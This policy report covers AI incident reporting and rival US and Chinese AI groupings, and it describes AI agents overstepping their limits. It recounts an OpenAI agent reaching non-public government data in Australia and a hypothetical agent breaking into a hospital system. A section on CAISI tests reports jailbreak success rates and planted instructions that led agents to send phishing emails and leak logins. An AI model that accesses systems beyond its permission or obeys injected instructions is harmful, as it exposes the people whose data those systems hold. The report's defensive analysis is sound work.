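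The British government has promised less. Narayan, the AI minister, announced in October that it would consider how to use legislation to require reports of serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants the duty to cover near misses too, and it wants a regulator separate from the British safety institute, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

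Finland and Estonia have written a letter calling for an EU response plan, and Hungary has proposed a network of contact points. Hungary's proposal resembles the IAEA's list of contact points, which is probably the easiest part of the nuclear system to copy. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, but it connects only those two governments.

These plans would help other countries less than they might appear to. Repairs to a hosted model also benefit users in other countries, but a warning must go separately to the owner of each affected system, and an Australian law would oblige OpenAI to warn only Australia. If the company builds one procedure for all incidents, a ministry elsewhere may benefit from it, but that would again be the company's choice.

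### What a country needs before a warning is useful

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, said that notices must be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The agency that receives a notice must also be ready to act on it. Services Australia has security analysts on duty day and night and contract testers who could confirm the flaw, yet confirming it took five days, and the prime minister's office heard only after nine days.

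The agency was slow to deal with other breaches too. Between July 2019 and June 2025 it processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to an audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Australia is one of the world's richer countries, yet only 82% of the central government bodies surveyed rated themselves as having an incident response plan, according to figures from the Australian National Audit Office.

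If OpenAI sent the same email to Malawi's health ministry, someone would need to be reading the inbox and know whom to call. A technician would have to compare the company's account with the server's logs, as Services Australia did. If the server deleted its logs after 60 days, a warning after 84 days would come too late for that check, and the ministry would have to take OpenAI's word for what the agent had seen. Someone would also need the authority to switch the system off. Researchers can manage for weeks without a statistics portal, but if the system held patient records, nurses would need paper copies before it was switched off.

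A country can name a contact point and keep records for a year at little cost. Security analysts are much more expensive, so capacity building, or a team that several countries share, could help most there.

### Secrecy while a flaw is open

A public warning can help attackers. If OpenAI had announced in August that its agent had found a way into the Medicare portal, criminals would have known where to look while the portal was still online. The danger has probably grown, because AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warned in June. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that time had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

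This is a good reason to delay a public announcement, but not to delay telling the portal's owner, since only the owner can repair the flaw and any delay leaves it open for longer. Services Australia also wanted confidentiality. After learning of the breach, its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The case for silence weakened once the portal was offline on 15 September, although officials still had to check whether other systems were at risk.

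OpenAI also waited because it wanted to understand the facts. A hasty notice can be wrong, and a small security team can waste days on a false alarm. Each extra warning also competes for attention with many others. ASD issued more than 4,400 warnings of potentially malicious activity in a year, an 80% increase, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. But waiting did not produce a complete account. When the government announced the breach, Marles described the agents' contact with three other official websites as normal use of public information. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public. The nuclear convention's approach of sending a short notice at once and details later suits this uncertainty better, and Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had reached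 the same view.

Secrecy is harder to manage when many countries share a software flaw. In October, researchers used an OpenAI model to find critical flaws in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and Australian officials took several government sites down to repair them. Everyone using the language needed the repair, but publishing a repair also shows attackers what was wrong. Governments with early private notice can prepare, while others can start only when the repair is published and attackers can see it too. By Burke's figure, they would have about ten hours, whereas Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice an email.

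Telling every government the details in advance would almost certainly cause a leak. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, partly solve this problem by announcing the date of a serious security update beforehand without describing the flaw. A ministry with one technician could then make sure that person was at work that day.

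## The dialogue between the United States and China

Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email to a public inbox because no arrangement between governments covered such a case. About two weeks after that email, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, but no other government takes part.

### From Geneva to Lima

Washington and Beijing recognised in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, calls the outcomes modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House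 and Seth Center of the State Department, and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans came to manage particular risks, while Beijing saw the meeting as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks.

The clearest result came that November in Lima, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which appeared before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Every country would benefit if the understanding helped prevent a nuclear war. But it probably changed little for the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already required a human in the loop, and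 it gave neither government a way to verify the other's compliance.

Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had helped run it continued after the change of administration in Washington in January 2025. Asia Society attributes the channel's end mainly to how it was staffed. A replacement channel would need officials who stay in their jobs when a president leaves.

### The summits of 2026

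Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI. Expectations were low. In July Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the first meeting might settle basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report that ThePrint carried, that Chinese officials doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, and that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

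The first round took place in New York in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it as part of their eighth round of trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House published the results. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) lists them as a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House did not define what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

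The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House announced an agreement to speak of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue".

Putting AI inside the trade consultations gives the talks two powerful leaders and a regular calendar, which the Geneva talks lacked, but it also exposes them to disputes over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the calmer relationship.

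Bessent gave a fuller account of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

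### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the second day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. According to China's summary of the meeting, both sides also pledged to cooperate more on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and the American government had not yet published its own summary.

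The summit did not visibly advance the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" a mechanism whose scope and operation remain unclear. This is a weaker commitment than the one Bessent described nine days earlier. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether officials could turn the leaders' earlier agreements into working arrangements.

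The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement after the talks included such an agreement. Xi's published remarks on human control concern AI in general.

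Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of major military operations. The second phrase would leave out most of what an army does with AI, such as choosing a single target. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An oral promise that one side has described on television, with no definition or monitoring, is weak evidence that either army has changed its practice.

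The promised November round of the dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business magazine, still described the round as set for November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news group, gives the date as the 27th, three days before the deadline set in September, and says that officials had prepared the agenda and the list of participants in online and face-to-face meetings. The UDN article shows that the two governments planned the round, but not that it took place or produced anything.

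### How an incident channel would work

Suppose a Californian company tests an AI agent by asking it to collect health statistics, and the agent breaks into a Chengdu hospital's booking system. The booking system stops working, and the hospital turns patients away. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American computers and have to decide whether the United States has attacked the hospital.

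For a warning to reach the hospital in time, the company must first notice what its agent has done and tell the American government. Officials then check whether the incident crosses a threshold that the two governments have agreed on. If it does, technical staff in Washington contact their counterparts in Beijing, explain what happened and help them stop it. The Chinese government then warns the hospital. Triolo described the middle steps of this process to VOA. Both governments would need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then a common threshold, and probably dedicated technical staff in existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.

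The first link is the weakest. American federal law did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, which the company took 55 days to document. After a delay that long, the Chinese government would already have drawn its own conclusions about the hospital. Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, but they are aimed at the organisation that suffers an incident. They may not cover a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's network abroad.

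Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo expects an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country to be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accident that shuts down a hospital. Stan reports that the American side proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security. A breach like Medicare's would meet Triolo's test but probably not the other two. Triolo's test would also produce far more warnings, and staff who receive several trivial notices a week may be slow to read one about a hospital shutdown.

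Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel cannot treat them alike, because a government that has launched an attack could use it to call the attack an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, doubts that either government could currently assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The American side would need to show evidence, perhaps the instructions that the company gave the agent and a record of what the agent did.

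Such a record could reveal how the company trains its models, what they can do and how to get past their safeguards. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could limit a first notice to the time, the affected network and the internet addresses the agent used. The hospital's technicians could block the agent with that information, but it would do less to convince a suspicious general.

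A line of communication also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese government declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers. Sisson says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders. For an incident at a hospital or a bank, technicians allowed to speak without a minister's approval would be faster, and a political dispute might be less likely to stop them from talking.

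Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, proposed a more demanding arrangement before the November round. The two governments would classify risks together, set a time limit for warnings, specify what information they must share, and decide what happens if one side fails to give notice. The 1986 nuclear convention has no penalty for failing to give notice, and the American government is unlikely to accept one. The commentary also quotes the California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thinks federal cooperation will be slow and that his state could go first, although California is not part of the channel between the two governments.

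| Part of the channel | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies' reports to their own government | No general federal duty in the United States; Chinese rules aimed at organisations that suffer an incident |
| Threshold for a warning | None announced |
| Technical staff | Safety institutes exist in both countries, but neither government has announced who would do the work |
| Line between the governments | Agreed in principle, with no public sign that it operates |
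| Warnings to other countries | No published provision |

### What other countries could gain

The greatest benefit the dialogue could bring other countries is preventing a crisis. Tsinghua CISS, a security centre, warns that either side could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for intentional escalation. AI Safety in China, a newsletter that follows Chinese debates, reports a similar warning from a Tsinghua scholar about malfunctioning systems. If the two governments retaliated against each other's networks, the damage would spread, and could reach a port in Mozambique or a bank in Malawi. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine and crippled the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk.

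This gain requires little goodwill. Speaking in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) about the unofficial AI talks that Brookings and Tsinghua run, David Edelman said that such dialogue depends on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Both governments want to avoid an unintended war. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the channel has helped, because its first useful warning might become public only years later, if at all.

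Sharing testing methods could have a more visible effect in user countries. Suppose Chinese and American testers compare how they check whether a model helps a novice hack into a power grid, and a Chinese developer then adopts the stricter method. If the developer finds and fixes a problem before publishing the model's weights, a ministry in Malawi that downloads the model gets the safer version. The gain might be larger for Chinese models than for American ones, because many user countries rely on Chinese open-weight models and none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by the end of 2025.

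Several things would limit these safety benefits for other countries. Users can remove many safeguards from a downloaded model, although some measures, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, are harder to undo. The exchange would probably not cover accuracy in languages such as Chichewa. Testers may also hold back their best methods, because a method for revealing a model's hidden hacking skills also helps a rival develop them. Bessent spoke only of exchanging good practice, which does not require developers to change their tests.

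In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri calls for the next talks to go further and cover what developers must do before they release a system. Shared minimum requirements would help user countries more than an exchange of methods, since they could apply to the models that most of these countries buy or download. Both governments would also have to enforce them at home, and the American government's pre-release tests are voluntary.

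The two governments could widen their arrangement later. Yuyuan Tantian wants the talks to let more countries be heard, and Brookings lists a wider international role among the issues the two sides must settle. As a modest first step, the two governments could promise to warn a third country when an incident affects it. If a Chinese company's AI agent entered a Kenyan tax office's computer systems, Beijing would tell Nairobi as well as Washington. The promise would need no treaty, and Kenya would need only a contact point. The published September terms contain no such promise, but once the two governments had agreed on a definition of an incident and a form for reporting it, other states could copy both.

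### Limits of the talks

As announced, the channel would not have covered most of the serious agent incidents that became public in 2026. Neither the United States nor China would have had a duty to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. An American official who learned of the breach might have warned Australia anyway, because it is an ally. Malawi would be less likely to get such a warning, because it is not an ally and its officials have fewer contacts in either government.

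Neither government has accepted a slowdown in developing more capable models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he said he opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology. Bessent argued after the summit that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In its published remarks, China calls for human control and coordination but does not propose a limit on development. But in the United States, employees of leading laboratories have called for pacing frontier development, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a pause.

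The United States and China each find it hard to slow AI development alone because they fear being overtaken. An agreement to slow down together could remove that fear, so its absence from the published agenda is a loss for people who consider the pace dangerous. The net effect on user countries is less clear. They would have more time to repair their networks before attackers gained stronger tools, but they might also wait longer for better diagnostic systems.

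The published agenda does not cover access either, and nothing in it would have given foreign users notice of the June order against Anthropic's models or a way to appeal against it. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the American government announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Those rules affect the host countries, whose data-centre operators may lose Chinese customers. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. Both governments are also competing for partners through rival groupings, and each has more reason to offer access through those groupings than in talks with its main competitor.

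### Stability or rule by two powers

American analysts mostly expect a narrow result. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September outcome may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that neither country wants to bind itself, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sees a conversation about risks as the realistic short-term goal. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America would count a channel for sharing observations as an important start.

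These are low standards, and the talks could meet them without affecting a user country. Still, the evidence so far supports the analysts. The first American-Chinese channel disappeared within a year, and the second had not announced a definition of an incident by late November.

Chinese commentary is more hopeful about third countries. A researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing institute with ties to the Chinese security ministry, argued in Global Times (2026) that dialogue between the two powers reduces miscalculation and gives other countries stable conditions for cooperating on technology. In this view, regional organisations such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could then complement the dialogue by raising their own concerns and building ways to report safety incidents.

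The argument about miscalculation is sound, and it would hold even if the two powers agreed on nothing else. The rest of the article also serves Chinese commercial interests. It warns that very strict regional rules could become market barriers and asks countries to stay open to foreign companies that comply with the rules. But a government in Southeast Asia might want strict rules because it has no seat in the bilateral talks, and a market-access condition is one of its few ways to influence a foreign developer.

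The columnist Gideon Rachman took a much darker view of Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he called the three-way meeting "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference at which American, British and Soviet leaders discussed the future of countries that were not present. He found the Shenzhen meeting chilling even though the leaders agreed nothing of significance. He thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

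The comparison is premature for the AI talks. The two governments have not divided the world between them. They have not even announced what counts as an incident, and each still wants to win customers from the other. But user countries could lose influence without any such bargain. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, supports dialogue with China but insists that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, and the United States has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. If the United States discusses AI risks seriously only with China, forums that include more countries will have less to decide.

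How the two governments define an incident will be an early test of this worry. If they count only harm to their own territory, their officials would have no agreed reason to pass on a warning about a breach in Nairobi, even if they were the only people who knew of it. A definition that covers harm anywhere would require little more of them, and other governments could ask for it before the text is final. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where several middle powers will also be represented.

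## Two rival groupings: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

While American and Chinese officials discuss accidents with each other, both governments are recruiting other countries into groupings built around their own technology. The US State Department launched Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", in December 2025, and the Chinese government launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. User countries join mainly to get chips, investment, models and training, and the texts their governments sign contain little about safety.

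### What Pax Silica members sign

Pax Silica's first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, counted 25 by August 2026, after India, several Gulf and European states and the European Union had joined. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, also counts Taiwan. He lists the common criticisms that the grouping is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is better placed than its alternatives.

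In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments agree to work together on every layer of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". They will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, set quantities or dates, or provide a remedy for a member that loses access. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), describes it as non-binding.

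Pax Silica membership did little to protect Britain and Japan from the American order of June 2026. They had been members for six months when Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and they lost access to Fable 5 like other countries. At the second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington on 25 June, governments including those of Germany and Argentina joined a partnership on frontier models while the order still kept their citizens from using one.

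Members' duties are also loosely worded. Members will cooperate in enforcing their own rules that protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They will also coordinate against overcapacity and dumping, complaints the United States often makes about China. The State Department said at the launch that the grouping was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed it, told reporters that the strategy was to give the United States an edge no competitor could match, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026).

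A companion text from June 2026, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, has 35 signatories. They support "pro-innovation" regulation, investment in data centres and wider access to computing power. A ministry could still require tests in a local language before a hospital could use a model, but foreign suppliers could cite the statement to oppose the requirement.

The American government is offering modest funding. The State Department announced a $250 million fund in March, but in early December Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described it as proposed. According to the same report, it is unclear who will pay for and monitor a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. The American and Philippine governments plan a 4,000-acre industrial zone north of Manila. Members can also expect training through the Foundry School, which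 the State Department is developing with Stanford University, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*.

On safety, the declaration says only that "trustworthy systems are essential" to security and prosperity. It has no provision for testing models or reporting incidents. Ten members went a little further on 15 November, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They proposed five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience" (SI stands for super intelligence). That group could take up model testing, but the rest of the declaration concerns protecting technology and infrastructure from hostile states, which would not stop a clinic's model from getting doses wrong.

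### The American export programme

Pax Silica is closely linked to the American AI Exports Program, which Donald Trump created by executive order in July 2025 to promote sales of American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department. Each package must include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they need. If the department selects a package, American agencies can support it with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or technical assistance.

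If Malawi's health ministry bought such a package, it would get a working system much faster than by buying each part separately, and perhaps on cheap credit, but it would depend on one country for all the parts. The order leaves export controls in place, so the companies might still need a licence for the chips, and Washington could restrict the model later. The companies must cover security in their proposals, but they do not have to show that the model is accurate in Chichewa.

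Helberg defends this kind of dependence. According to Brussels Report (2026), he contrasts the "innovation sovereignty" that Pax Silica promotes with the "digital sovereignty" of the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which he thinks leads countries to spend money duplicating each other's work. He is right about the waste, since Malawi, for example, would gain little from training its own frontier model. But a country that avoids this waste may still want a second supplier, which a single national package makes harder to add.

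### What the Chinese organisation offers

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding WAICO on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total later reached 38. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29.

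The agreement is a treaty, so it has more legal force than the Pax Silica texts, and each government has to approve it domestically. In November China became the first of the 38 governments to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), which described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November.

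WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in the former Soviet region. The Russian business site Klerk.ru also lists exchanges of technology and experience, coordination of national strategies, joint research and education, and help in bringing AI into industry and medicine. Neither account mentions a budget, a number of chips or a duty to supply any model.

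The clearest benefit so far is membership in the Shanghai organisation, which lets governments take part in writing its standards. Ten African governments are founders, whereas Kenya is the only African member of the network of national AI safety institutes. How much influence the ten will have is uncertain, because China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and holds the treaty.

China was also giving aid for AI before the organisation existed. AidData, a research group at an American university, counted Chinese state grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to Business Standard. Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana are among the largest recipients. Twice as many countries have received this money as have signed the agreement, so membership has not been a condition for receiving it.

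The Chinese side states safety as a founding aim more plainly than the American side does. A Kazakh government summary carried by Mail.ru's news service describes common approaches to governance, standards and the safe development of AI, for civilian purposes only. But the organisation has not announced any tests, thresholds or incident reports. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran has an interest in that access because American sanctions restrict what it can buy.

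### Kazakhstan in both

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for artificial intelligence, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Most reports describe Kazakhstan as the only country in both. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also lists Qatar, a Pax Silica member, among the Shanghai signatories. This is probably a mistake, because in October RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* still found no other country in both.

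Kazakhstan's government hoped for different things from each grouping. Its announcement about Pax Silica, *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (Newsfile, 2026), listed investment in data centres, mineral processing, chip-related industry and technology transfer. The government hoped to move beyond selling raw materials. It wanted the Shanghai organisation to give it a part in setting standards, a regional office for Central Asia and the first meeting in Astana, but the first summit went to Beijing.

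The largest promise came from the American side. In June the AI ministry and the state-controlled operator Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with the chipmaker Nvidia. The partners plan a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city with cheap electricity. The minister says it will hold 100,000 Nvidia processors and cost $10 billion, forty times the proposed Pax Silica fund. Construction has started, and on 2 October the partners signed an initial agreement for a data centre. The minister plans to open 186 megawatts in 2027, less than a fifth of the one gigawatt the government eventually wants.

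Kazakhstan acquired its current AI hardware and models before it joined either grouping. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Developers built the two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, on Meta's open weights, so nobody can take those models away. Google has agreed to run a cloud site in Astana.

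Chinese contributions are harder to count. Officials in Kazakhstan put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, but that figure covers the whole economy and predates the Shanghai organisation. Kazakhstan has proposed a "Kazakhstan-China Digital Bridge" for research, technology transfer and trade. According to RUSI, China supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI systems.

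No delivery of chips or models can yet be credited to either membership. The country joined Pax Silica in the same month as the Firebird agreements, so Washington may have encouraged the deal, but cheap power and minerals would have attracted Nvidia's partners anyway. Investors were already interested in the country for the reasons Helberg gave when he welcomed it.

### Washington's demand and Beijing's reply

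In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that the American government was preparing to tell the 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity statement, in a letter, that it would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's. The draft, which the Russian newspaper Vedomosti quotes at more length, describes the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that a country cannot keep while taking part in duplicate initiatives with conflicting aims. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the letter a loyalty test.

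The State Department later took a similar position in public, telling Business Standard that countries cannot be "trusted partners" while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision of the technology. The word "substantively" leaves room for interpretation. A government that signed in Shanghai and sends a junior diplomat to meetings might still qualify, but one that hosts the regional office, as Kazakhstan has offered to do, probably would not. The declaration promises access only to trusted partners, so a country that loses that status also falls outside the promise.

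Beijing rejected the demand. Its embassy in Washington objected to politicising trade and technology, and Chinese officials said that making countries choose would slow progress everywhere, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). The embassy told Business Standard that "AI should not be owned by major countries". China gives up little by taking this position, because it has fewer rich allies to lose. As Brookings specialist Kyle Chan explains, Beijing must court third countries, while Washington already has a strong network.

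ChinaTechNews reports that Beijing, despite its commitment to openness, has considered restricting overseas access to Chinese models on national security grounds. It has not announced such a rule. If it does, a country that joined the Shanghai organisation to escape American controls could face Chinese ones.

In September, Radio Free Europe's Kazakh service, Радио Азаттык, wrote in *Pax Silica или WAICO* that Kazakhstan had reportedly been under pressure to choose between the two groupings. It had not left either by late October. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did Germany or most other members, so this does not show that Washington had punished it.

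### Control and cost

The AI system a hospital runs affects it more than the declarations its government signs. A model hosted by a Chinese company carries the same risk of a cutoff as one hosted by an American company, and only running a downloaded copy removes that risk. Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, a country that wants to avoid a foreign cutoff often ends up using Chinese technology.

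The American government cannot remove Nvidia's chips once they are in a data centre in Ekibastuz. But Kazakhstan would need American licences to replace them, and Firebird would still have to obey American law, even if the data centre ran a Chinese model.

AI Central's *Tug-of-War* says that the top models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba cost roughly 60 to 90% less per token than their American equivalents. AI Central is a blog, so the range is best treated as approximate. At OpenAI's price for Sol, the nurses' service in Malawi would cost about $51,000 a year to answer 4,000 questions a day. At the discount the blog reports, it would cost between $5,000 and $20,000, and the savings could pay for someone to check the answers.

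A model can cost more than its price per token suggests, though, if it needs more tokens or more attempts to finish a task. In 2025, CAISI, the American testing institute, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found that a small OpenAI model performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model at 35% lower cost on average.

| What a ministry uses | Who can end access | Cost | Who has tested it |
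|---|---|---|---|
| American hosted model | The provider or the American government | Highest per token for the top models | The developer, and often the American and British institutes, which publish little about particular models |
| Chinese hosted model | The provider or the Chinese government | Roughly 60–90% less per token, according to AI Central | The developer, and Chinese regulators if it is open to the public in China |
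| Chinese open-weight model on the ministry's own machines | Nobody, once it has a copy | No charge per token, but the ministry pays for machines and staff | The developer, CAISI for some models, and anyone who downloads it |

American companies have also been buying Chinese models. AI Central reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens US firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, rose from about 11% before February to a weekly share of over 30%, peaking at 46%. The blog links the rise to the June order, which gave customers a reason to look for alternatives. But the baseline is from months before the order, so lower prices and better models probably account for part of the rise.

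### Safeguards of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI published the most direct comparison of safeguards in September 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models they examined, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also planted hostile instructions for AI agents to find. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, the agents that followed them sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

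These weaknesses affect a user country in different ways. Malawian nurses do not try to jailbreak their own service, so the 94% figure mostly concerns people whom a criminal might attack with the model's help, and they are at risk whether or not their government uses Chinese AI. Planted instructions threaten the ministry directly. If it let an agent read incoming emails and update patients' records, a stranger could email the agent instructions to forward those records. The ministry would be much safer using the model only to answer questions, or requiring a person to approve anything the agent sends.

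CAISI is part of the American government, which wants countries to buy American models and had asked the institute to examine Chinese ones, so a second test would be useful. DeepSeek's own account is consistent with CAISI's findings, however. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers rated the R1 model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. They rated it higher when combined with the company's risk control system, which filters requests and answers. DeepSeek runs that system on its own service, but a ministry that downloads the model gets only the built-in safety and has to add a filter itself.

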